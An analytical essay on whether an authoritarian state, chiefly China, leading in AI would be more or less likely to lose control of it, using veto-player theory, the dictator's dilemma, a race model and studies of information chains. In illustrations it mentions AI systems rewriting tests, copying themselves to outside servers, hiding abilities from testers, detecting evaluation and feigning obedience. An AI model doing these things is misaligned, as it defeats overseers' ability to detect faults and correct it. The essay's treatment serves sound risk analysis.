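# If an Authoritarian State Led in Advanced AI: Effects on the Risk of Losing Control

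## The question and what it depends on

AI systems sometimes pursue goals that their developers or operators did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. For example, a programming system told to make software pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead. People catch and correct most faults of this kind. The most serious case is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Experts disagree about how likely that is, and about whether an autocracy that led the world in AI would be more or less likely than a democracy to lose control of the technology. China is the main case because its developers are closer to the frontier than those of any other authoritarian state.

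Some researchers use "loss of control" more broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI systems disrupt something they rely on, such as the food supply. The paper adds that control is always relative to someone. This matters for autocracies because a ruler might control AI while the population has no say over it. Such a ruler has not lost control in the narrower sense.

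An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers in free elections. Political scientists usually sort autocracies by who controls policy and appointments. In a party regime, such as Vietnam, a ruling party controls them through its own committees. In a military regime, a group of officers governs, as in Argentina from 1976 to 1983. In a monarchy, such as Saudi Arabia, a royal family holds power and passes it on. In a personalist regime, neither party nor army can effectively check the leader, as in Libya under Muammar Gaddafi. Real states mix these types. China is a party regime, but in 2018 its legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and scholars disagree about how personalist Xi Jinping's rule has become.

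### How near China is to leading

A leading AI power is a state whose developers have the most capable AI systems, by a margin that lets it shape how people use them. China is not one today. Its best-known models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run or alter the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days such models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

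Other measurements are similar but vary more. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. The top open model in that area is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. All these figures describe open-weight models, and they roughly indicate China's position only because Chinese companies make most of the strong ones. In the timeline of key releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), every entry from February to August 2026 is a Z.AI or Moonshot model. The figures also leave out anything that developers on either side have built but not released.

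Limited access to chips holds Chinese developers back. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centers abroad. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One source blames this partly on American companies' defenses against distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a more capable one. How much Chinese progress depends on distillation is disputed. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of it, but analysts in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening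 the gap with the US* (2026) also point to other explanations, and the companies have learned to do more with less computing power.

The American developer Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in export controls and stopped distillation. It adds that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in these policies.

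A Chinese lead is hypothetical, but the gap is only a few months, and a change in chip supply or one good research idea could close it. If China did pull ahead in the next few years, its lead would probably be narrow. A narrow lead gives any government less time to stop and fix a faulty system before a rival catches up, so Beijing would face that pressure largely regardless of its form of government. A fair comparison should therefore be between China leading by a few months and the United States leading by a few months.

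### Four steps to averting a loss of control

Suppose that a company's newest model has begun to copy itself to outside servers, or to sabotage the tests meant to reveal its faults. A state can keep this from growing into a loss of control only if someone detects the failure, the report reaches the people who can decide what to do, they choose to act, and the people who receive the order obey it.

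Chin and colleagues describe a similar loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. For governments, reporting should be a separate step, because the engineer who sees the problem is almost never the official who can stop the project, and there are several layers of people with their own worries between them.

Detection is hard everywhere, and much of the difficulty is technical and would affect Beijing and Washington alike. The latest edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. It also warns that leading developers now use AI to oversee other AI, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight itself. The form of government may still affect how many people look for problems. An autocracy can send inspectors into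 a company without much legal argument, while a democracy tends to have more outsiders, such as journalists and independent testers, who investigate without being invited.

Most critics expect an autocracy to fail at reporting problems, since subordinates who fear punishment withhold bad news. In a democracy, too, a company about to release a product or sell shares has reasons to play down a fault, and its staff may have signed agreements that discourage them from talking about it.

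An authoritarian state may, however, have an advantage when it comes to making decisions. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. A ruler who faces few veto players can halt a project in a day, while an American president who tried might face a lawsuit, a divided Congress and a wealthy industry. But if the same ruler decides to continue the project, nobody can overrule him.

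A strong central state has many ways to pressure its companies, but they may not always obey. Local officials with growth targets have reasons to overlook violations, and a company in any country may comply only on paper. Nor can any government recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded copies. Because so many of China's best models are open-weight, an order from Beijing to shut one down might have little effect outside China, or even inside it.

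All four steps have to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Write the chance of averting the disaster as

P = p(detect) × p(report) × p(decide) × p(obey),

where each factor assumes that the steps before it have succeeded. Take two invented states. Both score 0.9 on detection and 0.9 on obedience. One has open reporting and slow politics, with 0.9 for reporting and 0.6 for decision, and its total is about 0.44. The other has frightened officials and a decisive ruler, with 0.5 for reporting and 0.9 for decision, and its total is about 0.36. The decisive ruler does not make up for the silence below him, because he can act only on what he hears. With slightly different numbers the result reverses, and so the argument about regimes needs evidence on each step.

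The formula leaves out time and the steps' effects on each other. A report that arrives after a month may be as useless as none. If a ruler punishes people who bring bad news, people may also stop looking for it, which weakens detection as well as reporting. The formula also doesn't cover prevention. How often a dangerous fault arises depends mostly on how well developers train and test their models.

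### Who has answered, and how

The best-known answer is that an AI disaster is more likely in China. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in their Foreign Affairs essay *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China." They explained why in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*.

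Kelley began by noting that about four in five Chinese people were more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with roughly 35% of Americans. Kelley saw the danger in the causes of this optimism, not in the optimism itself. The causes were a loose safety culture, a drive to go where Americans hold back, and a long record of mishandled crises that the state then erases from public memory, which Kelley called "disaster amnesia." People who never hear of the accidents have no reason to demand caution. Kelley also pointed to the people who raised the alarm over contaminated blood in the 1990s, SARS in 2002 and COVID-19 in Wuhan, who faced harassment, detention or efforts to discredit them. Drexel added the case of He Jiankui, the scientist who edited the genes of human embryos. Of the four steps, the whistleblower cases concern reporting, while the safety culture mostly concerns prevention and,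 to some extent, detection.

CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Drexel and Caleb Withers, repeats the thesis in stronger words. It refers to the "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes will originate in China and gives three reasons: the Communist Party's push to speed up AI development, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents. But the claim covers much more than loss of control. Drexel and Withers define a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and causes large losses of life or economic vitality. Their examples include biological weapons, a financial meltdown set off by AI trading, and an accidental exchange of fire between automated command systems. They list loss of control as one of many contributing problems. A reader could therefore accept their claims about bioweapons and financial crashes without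 taking a view on whether Beijing would let a misaligned system escape.

There are other reasons for caution about the thesis. The accidents that Drexel and Kelley mention are real, but a list of failures in one country cannot show that failures are more common there than elsewhere. China's haste may also come partly from being behind, so it might hurry less if it led. Drexel and Kelley's 2023 finding that few Chinese voices spoke about AI risk, and that those few were peripheral, is now dated. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes assessing loss-of-control risk among its research priorities. Its steering committee includes the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the heads of well-known Chinese institutes, and its contributors include staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Their participation does not show whether they influence China's leadership, a harder question that Drexel and Kelley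 also raised.

The argument has been more even on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, posted in April 2025, Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, asked whether anyone had justified the common assumption that an American AGI would be better. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most tasks. Several replies defended a US lead. One held that Chinese censorship would hide warning signs from the world, and that courts, voters and a free press would push an American project toward responsible decisions. Another pointed to China's much smaller safety community and asked which Chinese labs had published detailed safety plans, and whether any of their staff had resigned in protest. Others objected that top labs publish little wherever they are, and that people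 in China do discuss extinction risk, though more quietly. One commenter said the realistic choice is whether China follows six to twelve months behind or three to six, rather than whether America or China gets AGI.

In June 2026, the same forum published *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, which makes the opposite case. The author argues that a party preoccupied with holding power will see a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, as a threat to itself. China also seems more willing than the United States to put other goals ahead of speed. It has turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, even after Washington lifted a ban on their sale, to build up its own chip industry, and it has publicized court rulings that protect workers whom AI might replace. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Adding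 $56 billion, the highest estimate of Chinese government funding that the author found, would still leave the Chinese total below a quarter of the American private figure.

These facts suggest that refusing foreign chips and protecting jobs slow AI down, but neither measure is about misalignment, and a government that slows AI to help its chip makers may speed up again once their chips are good enough. The author acknowledges that reporting is the weak point. In China, a worried engineer has to speak "up" and not "out," which works only if the official channel is open and the people receiving the report want to hear it. The author's starting assumption is that officials assigned to watch for trouble in an authoritarian system will ignore it or fix it only superficially.

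### Two questions that the debates merge

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is which leader would be more likely to lose control of AI, and the second is whose success would be worse if the AI obeyed. Arguments about whistleblowers and safety teams concern the first question, while those about the treatment of the Uyghurs, American foreign policy or who would share the new wealth almost entirely concern the second. A commenter in the 2025 thread argued that before asking what national leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence, one has to ask whether their country's labs seem likely to produce one. The 2026 essay also separates the two questions. It sees some Chinese advantages against a rogue system, but its author, as a citizen of a US ally, would mildly prefer an obedient system to be American.

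A little arithmetic shows how the answers combine. Let p be the chance that a given leader loses control, L the harm if that happens, and B the harm that the leader would do with AI that obeys. The expected harm is then

pL + (1 − p)B.

The harm from losing control (L) is about the same whoever built the system, while the probability of losing control (p) and the harm expected if control is kept (B) depend on which country leads. Suppose L is 100. An autocracy with p = 0.10 and B = 40 gives an expected harm of 46, and a democracy with p = 0.15 and B = 20 gives 32. In this made-up case the autocracy is less likely to lose control, but its lead has the higher expected harm, because B includes whatever it would do with AI it controls. That could include value lock-in, where one set of values governs the future and nobody can change it. A person can thus believe that Beijing would guard against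 rogue AI more carefully than Washington and still want Washington to lead. For those who think that nobody will be able to control such systems, p is close to 1 for every country, so B hardly affects the expected harm and it makes little difference which country leads.

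## Would a dictator fear AI he cannot control?

A country's risk of losing control of AI depends partly on how much its ruler wants to prevent it. Outsiders cannot observe that directly, so many writers infer how an autocrat will treat powerful AI from what he stands to gain or lose from it. Their inferences conflict, and in one case two writers draw opposite conclusions from the same fact about autocrats.

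### A subordinate nobody can punish

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks a dictator should be "terrified" of a very capable AI, because it would be another powerful subordinate, and one he had no chance of controlling. Harari points out that generals, governors and relatives killed, deposed or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no democratic revolution ever toppled one. In the book *Nexus* (2024), he adds that autocrats rule through terror, which does not work on an algorithm because the secret police cannot torture it or threaten its family.

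In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. In a dictatorship, it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual."

The argument is that the people most likely to bring down an autocrat are those who work for him. Powerful AI would work for him too, and he could not frighten it into obedience. Since he holds all the power, whoever manipulates him controls the state. He therefore has more to fear from AI than an elected leader has, and should handle it more carefully.

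The history is sound, but it also shows that fear of subordinates rarely stops rulers from relying on them. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax. Septimius Severus, who took power a few months later, dismissed the guardsmen but kept the guard, filling it with men from his own legions. A ruler who fears betrayal usually looks for a more loyal servant, and AI may look like one.

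A dictator cannot terrorize an AI, but this gives him less reason to fear it than it might seem. His engineers can retrain or delete a faulty system, which is more than he can do with a disloyal general, and he can terrorize the engineers. But they can correct only the faults they find, and frightened engineers may not report them.

Harari's claim about the single ruler fits personalist regimes better than those where a party leadership shares power. It also covers only one way of losing control. An AI system could instead copy itself to servers abroad, without having to persuade any head of state. Veitch (2025), a legal scholar in Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as others to autonomous AI because it escapes any state's law, much as polluted air crosses the border of even the most autocratic country. Harari and Veitch both argue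 by analogy, and neither offers measurements. Their claims are compatible if Harari's is about manipulating rulers and Veitch's is about systems that nobody can regulate.

Even if every step of the argument held, it would follow only that dictators should fear AI, not that they do. Harari advises Vladimir Putin and Nicolás Maduro not to rush to embrace AI, advice they would hardly need if they already feared it. He also considers it extremely unlikely that a single computer will take over the world, and worries more about new surveillance empires run with millions of AIs, a worry that makes sense only if rulers adopt the technology.

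### A ruler with a future to lose

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), by the economist Mancur Olson, compares rulers to bandits and suggests a different reason for caution. A roving bandit takes everything a village has because he will be gone tomorrow. A stationary bandit expects to keep the territory he controls, so he does better by taking a regular share and leaving people enough to invest. He will even pay for public order, since it increases what he can tax. Olson was explaining taxation, but the reasoning extends to AI. A ruler who expects to collect a share of his country's output for decades loses all of that income if AI destroys the country.

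This motive is stronger the longer he expects to rule. A ruler with a 95% chance of surviving each year in office can expect about 20 years of rule, so if he takes a gamble with a 5% chance of catastrophe, he loses, on average, one year's takings. A ruler with even odds of surviving each year can expect about two years, so he loses only a tenth of a year's takings on the same gamble. Olson made a similar point about taxes, arguing that an autocrat who doubts he will last behaves like a roving bandit. Xi Jinping, with no term limit and no obvious challenger, seems to have a long horizon, although he is 73.

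But AI may change how long a ruler lasts. A ruler with a 90% chance of surviving each year can expect ten years in power. If AI-run surveillance would raise that chance to 95%, he could expect 20. He would then accept a 5% risk of immediate catastrophe to get the surveillance, because 0.95 × 20 is 19 years, far more than ten, so the concern for the future that had made him careful would now give him a reason to hurry.

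Olson's reasoning does not clearly favor autocracies either. An elected leader may be out of office in four years, but Olson thought that a democratic majority has a larger stake in general prosperity than an autocrat does, because its members live on their own earnings as well as on what the government collects. How long a leader expects to rule also matters mostly for disasters that people would survive, since one that killed everyone would kill an outgoing president as well as a dictator.

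### Machines in place of soldiers

The danger from subordinates also gives a dictator a reason to want AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, and human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been an important check on power throughout history. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI much more advanced than today's would remove this check, because a leader could replace these people with systems that obey him alone, a property it calls singular loyalty. A leader with such systems could stage a coup without supporters and then replace even his closest allies.

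Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies similar reasoning to armies. Many autocrats practice coup-proofing, which means making military decisions to prevent rival centers of power, even if this weakens the army's ability to fight. They may, for example, promote officers for reasons other than merit. The pilots of a fighter squadron could in theory turn their weapons on the regime, whereas a few loyalists could direct a large robotic force from a central command post. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, expects autocrats to seem skeptical at first, because a ruler who wants to centralize force will not want to delegate it to machines. Later, distrust of their own people could lead them to embrace AI increasingly. He thinks the incentive may be especially strong in Leninist regimes such as China, which tend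 not to set rival armed forces against one another as other autocracies do.

Horowitz extends this argument to nuclear weapons. An autocrat may worry that soldiers who secretly oppose him will disobey a launch order, and automation would let him rely on fewer of them. This is a prediction, and Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence so far on how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems. He also expects nuclear states, whatever their form of government, to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident that their weapons would survive a first strike. In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, which counts against the prediction.

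Harari concludes that fear of betrayal would make a dictator cautious about AI, while Horowitz concludes it would make him hasty. Both can be right, because a ruler will give a task to a machine if he thinks it less likely to betray him than the person who does the task now. A general fear of betrayal makes him suspect both more, so it does not settle the choice. A ruler who has survived two coups may accept a system that a secure ruler would reject, because he trusts his officers even less. The theory fits both cautious and hasty autocrats, so it is a poor guide to what China would do.

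A dictator is also likely to misjudge the AI at first. Horowitz writes that people overrate many technologies early on and stop checking their output. This would affect any government, but an autocrat has a further problem, because the people who assure him that a system is loyal may owe their jobs to it.

Misalignment matters most when it is hidden. Few rulers would arm a system that openly disobeyed, but Forethought points out that a coup leader might unknowingly rely on AI that only pretends to obey, and that the coup might succeed until the systems seized power themselves. By then the leader may have removed the people who could have noticed the deception. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely signaled an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. A ruler who automates such posts to protect himself from disobedient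 officers also loses the people who might catch such errors.

A ruler's need for AI systems that really obey him could still do some good, because it gives him a reason to fund alignment research. He also has to worry about the companies that build them. The same study describes secret loyalties, in which a system appears to serve the state but works for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Testing for a hidden loyalty would use many of the same methods as testing for a hidden goal of the system's own, so a dictator who fears his AI companies might end up funding useful safety work.

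Elected leaders face the same temptation. In one of the study's scenarios, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first, even though the press protests and officials resign. Courts and legislatures can try to stop such a president, but in the scenario the judges let him proceed.

### Who can stop a project, and who can restart it

A ruler who came to fear AI would still have to act on that fear. How easily he could do so depends on the veto players he faces, the actors who must agree before policy can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis, who developed this idea, defines the winset in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) as the set of policies that every veto player would prefer to the status quo. If the winset is empty, policy cannot change.

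Suppose AI policy runs from 0, a complete halt, to 10, development at full speed, and now stands at 8. Each player prefers policies closer to his own ideal. A ruler whose ideal is 3 can move policy to 3 if he decides alone. If a legislature with an ideal of 7 must also agree, it will accept only points between 6 and 8, so the ruler can get no lower than 6. If a second chamber with an ideal of 9 must agree too, it will reject any slowdown, and policy will stay at 8.

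The same freedom lets a ruler restart a project he has stopped as soon as he hears that a rival is overtaking him. If he needed the consent of a legislature that still favored the halt, the project would stay closed. Tsebelis declines to say whether many veto players are better than few, because that depends on whether one likes the status quo. In the case of AI, having few is better while a country is racing toward a disaster and worse once it has stopped.

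The number of veto players does not separate democracies from autocracies. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) counts one each in Britain and Greece and many in the United States and Italy. A British government with a firm majority could in principle outlaw a type of AI system about as quickly as Beijing could. The count can also change while the constitution stays the same. Tsebelis does not separately count a player whose preferred policy lies between those of the other players, because that player adds no constraint. A ruling committee therefore counts as one veto player if its members all want what the leader wants, but may count as several if it has real factions.

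When a policy change needs only one actor's agreement, it is possible but not guaranteed. The Chinese government has ordered sudden halts in other fields, but whether it would do so for AI depends on what its leaders want and know.

A dictator's power to change policy alone also makes his promises less credible. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, most scholars assume that countries with fewer veto players adapt more easily but have more trouble committing to a policy. Suppose Beijing offered to pause its most advanced project if Washington did the same. American negotiators would know that China's leader could cancel the pause alone, perhaps in secret. Chinese negotiators would have a similar but milder worry, because although two-thirds of the Senate must approve an American treaty, presidents have left treaties without asking it, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic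 Missile Treaty in 2002. Each side would want inspections before relying on the other's promise.

### Racing at home and abroad

Rivals can push even a frightened ruler to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model of this, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

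If no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, all of them end up choosing

s = µ / (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. At that level no team gains by changing its precautions alone.

With four Chinese developers and one American, µ = 1 and e = 0.8, each developer chooses s = 1 / (0.8 × 5) = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If Beijing merged its four developers into one, two teams would remain, s would rise to 0.625, and the chance of disaster would halve to 37.5%.

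However, a merger might also change the enmity. Governments may mind losing to a rival state much more than companies mind losing to a competitor. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50% chance of disaster as two teams with an enmity of 1, because e × n is 2 in both cases. A merger that turned a commercial race into a national one could therefore leave the danger unchanged.

It is also unclear whether Beijing would want a merger. It has the power to end the race between Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI but has not done so. A single project would have safety advantages, which Forethought lists as less racing, more investment in precautions and better protection against the theft or escape of a model. But it would also make a coup easier, because there would be no independent developer with the skill to check its systems for secret loyalties. A ruler who fears a coup may therefore prefer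 several competing developers, even though the race would continue. Democracies face the same choice, and some Americans have called for a single national AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

Merging domestic developers would do nothing about the foreign rival. In the version of the model where every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team and on the enmity between them. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e is again 0.8. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level at least 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.25, overtaking leaves the second team with a 0.05 chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.25 × (1 − 0.8), which is also 0.05, so the second team has no reason to cut corners. If the leader took more care than this, the second team would gain by overtaking. The leader's safest winning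 choice is therefore

s = lead / e,

up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.25 and leaves a 75% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 allows 0.75 and leaves 25%.

These formulas do not include the form of government. It could raise enmity if a ruler believed that losing the race would end his regime, but many American politicians also regard Chinese dominance as intolerable.

The formulas themselves support only weak conclusions. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that each team knows how dangerous its own choices are, which is doubtful for any developer and especially for a ruler who relies on frightened officials. In one of their results, secrecy, a habit of autocracies, even lowers the risk. With two teams and both µ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster is one half if nobody knows anyone's capability and two-thirds if everyone knows everyone's. But they note that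 secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement to slow down.

### Fear of the machine or fear of dissent

An autocrat who restricts AI may be worried about what chatbots tell his citizens, or about company executives becoming too powerful, rather than about misalignment. Official warnings, such as an essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, are not enough to establish which, because a minister who wants AI under control could have any of these worries in mind.

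Two imaginary models show the difference between fearing dissent and fearing AI that can't be controlled. One discusses the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square with anyone who asks, but shuts down when its operators tell it to. The other repeats the party's positions perfectly, but hides its abilities from testers and has tried to copy itself to an outside server. A government that fears only dissent would ban the first model and release the second, while one that fears losing control of AI would stop the second, however useful and politically reliable it was.

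The rules a state writes give some indication of what it fears, though real cases are rarely clear-cut. A government that fears dissent would regulate the products the public uses and test them on forbidden topics. One worried about misalignment would also inspect systems that companies use only internally, and test for deception and resistance to shutdown. One worried about company executives would want party officials on company boards and checks for secret loyalties.

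How much a ruler gives up to restrict AI also helps show what he fears. His government loses little by blocking a chatbot that insults him, but a great deal by holding back a loyal model that would put the country ahead. The hardest test is whether he restricts the AI that his own army and security services use. A ruler who fears only dissent has every reason to exempt these systems from the rules, because he relies on them to suppress dissent. An elected government that examined commercial models strictly but exempted its own military would raise the same doubt about its motives.

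## How bad news reaches an authoritarian ruler

Even a ruler willing to stop a dangerous AI project can do so only if he learns of the danger. Political scientists use the term "information problem" for a ruler's difficulty in learning the truth from subordinates who fear the consequences of what they report or profit from it. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observed that a dictator can command worship but cannot find out whether it is sincere. The emperor Nero, for example, was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held music contests began sending him every prize, and their delegates begged him to sing at dinner. He concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music. Wintrobe argued that people tell a ruler less the more they fear him, so a more powerful ruler has more reason to feel insecure.

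Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turned this into a mathematical model. A ruler sees a public sign of his standing, such as a crowd's reaction to a speech. If he is popular, the crowd always cheers. If he is unpopular, it cheers anyway with probability q, which rises with the harshness of his rule. Let p be the chance that he is popular, as he judges it beforehand. Once he has heard cheering, the chance becomes

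p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 50% chance that the public supports him, and a crowd of supporters would always cheer. If a crowd that opposed him would cheer 20% of the time, hearing cheers raises his estimate to 83%. If fear would make it cheer 80% of the time, his estimate rises only to 56%, so he learns almost nothing. He can then call out the security forces, which is expensive and may be unnecessary, or trust the cheers and risk overthrow. In late 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke to a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He was visibly shocked when people jeered, and he was executed four days later.

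In the model, harsh rule does not always make a dictator less safe, because his security forces are already in place and he can easily use them against a threat that may not exist. A ruler worried about AI has no precaution that easy. He would have to halt his best systems every so often in case one was misaligned, and a larger secret police would not reduce what he loses by halting them.

### Loyal ministers and half-free newspapers

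Officials also stay silent when they do not understand what they should report. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why a dictator might appoint such people on purpose. A capable minister is better at judging how strong the ruler's enemies are, so he also knows when changing sides would benefit him. Dictators therefore give up some competence to get loyalty, especially when their hold on power is weak. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called the work a "toy model", useful for a rough idea but often impractical for forecasts. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) examines the same problem by considering what a subordinate could expect if the dictator fell. An able subordinate has better prospects under the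 next ruler, and so has less reason to protect the current one.

In AI, this trade-off between loyalty and expertise could do as much harm as fear does. A minister chosen for his loyalty might read that a model behaves differently when it detects a test and not realize that this is worth reporting. It is unclear how well this describes China. The Politburo chosen in 2022 included several men who had made their careers in the aerospace and arms industries, so Xi can evidently find people who are both loyal and technically trained, although not in AI.

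Some dictators allow a freer press because it reports on their officials. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argue that a ruler who depends on good administration needs to know which officials are failing. A freer press can reveal this, but it also shows citizens how many others are unhappy, which makes revolt easier. A ruler with oil can tolerate bad officials, so a freer press is not worth the risk to him. Consistent with this, they find that countries have less press freedom when they have more oil wealth, especially if they are not democracies. Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) describes a more flexible policy, in which the regime permits investigative reporting on low-ranking officials and cuts it back when social tension rises.

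Chinese newspapers can report some misconduct by low-level officials. Lingua Sinica cites a Southern Weekly report that the leaders of one township, the lowest of China's five levels of government, had run gambling sessions inside the local police station and pressed a subordinate to file false expenses to pay for their banquets. But Zhuang (2022), in *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship*, found that local papers underreport corruption scandals involving high-level officials from their own province, even though readers are more interested in these scandals.

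A Chinese journalist could probably expose a small company's faulty chatbot, but a fault in a leading developer's flagship model would be much closer to the top of the state. If Lorentzen is right, censors would also tighten limits on reporting during a crisis, when the ruler most needs to know what is happening.

### A report that must pass five levels

Suppose news of an AI failure must pass from an engineer to a team leader, then to the company's management, a regulator, a minister, and finally the ruler. If each of the five below the ruler passes it on with probability 0.8, it reaches the ruler with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

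Now add a channel that avoids all five, such as an inspector who discovers the failure half the time. The ruler stays ignorant only if both routes fail, so his chance of learning the truth is

1 − (0.67 × 0.5) = 0.66.

He gains more from this mediocre inspector than he would from halving the silence at every level, since 0.9⁵ is only 0.59.

Hearing nothing should reassure him very little. Say he starts with a 10% suspicion that something is wrong, and that nobody raises false alarms. If there is a failure, the chain stays silent 67% of the time. If there is none, it is always silent. After hearing nothing, he should put the chance of a failure at

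(0.10 × 0.67) / (0.10 × 0.67 + 0.90) = 0.07.

This is the same calculation as for the cheering crowd, with silence in place of cheers. The silence lowers his estimate only from 10% to 7%. If the inspector also finds nothing, it falls to just under 4%.

Every large organization has such layers. A president served by five people with the same habits would be just as ignorant as the dictator. The form of government matters if it changes how honestly people report at each level or how many separate channels reach the leader.

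The example also treats all failures alike, which understates the problem. Suppose half of them embarrass nobody, and everyone passes these on. The other half could end careers, and each person passes them on with probability 0.6. The average at each level is still 0.8, and the ruler now hears of 54% of all failures, which looks like an improvement. But he hears of only 8% of the embarrassing ones. Because he receives plenty of bad news, he may believe that his officials hide nothing.

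### What researchers have measured

*Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) found selective reporting of this kind in China. Pan and Chen used leaked emails from the propaganda department of one prefecture, the level of government between the county and the province. The department collects online complaints that anger the public and is supposed to report them to the province. It also kept internal reports, so Pan and Chen could compare what it knew with what it passed on. They sorted the complaints from January to November 2014 by who was accused of wrongdoing.

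| Target of the complaint | Complaints collected | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture's own government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Six counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Six counties without such ties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints, including those about services | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

A county counted as having ties to the prefecture's leaders if at least two of them were born or had worked there. Provincial authorities heard that a police chief in one county had tortured suspects, but not that city-management officers in another had beaten people for amusement. The pattern remained when Pan and Chen accounted for the tone of a complaint, the number of people affected and whether provincial authorities could have learned of the problem in other ways.

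The prefecture's propaganda department seldom needed to lie or censor, because it could leave complaints out of its reports. About 84% of the complaints were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor, so provincial officials could have read them there. The head of a prefecture's propaganda department depends on the prefecture's leaders for promotion, not on the propaganda officials one level up. Leaving a complaint out of a report is also less risky than inventing a figure.

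The study covers one prefecture and one channel, and provincial leaders may have heard more by telephone. Pan and Chen reply that other channels should make officials more careful about hiding things, which makes it more significant that they still did. The study also concerns corruption, which officials hide to protect themselves. An AI failure might be more like a complaint about a smelly garbage station, which the prefecture had less reason to hide. Local leaders would have more reason to hide an AI failure if they had put public money into the company responsible or promised Beijing a national champion.

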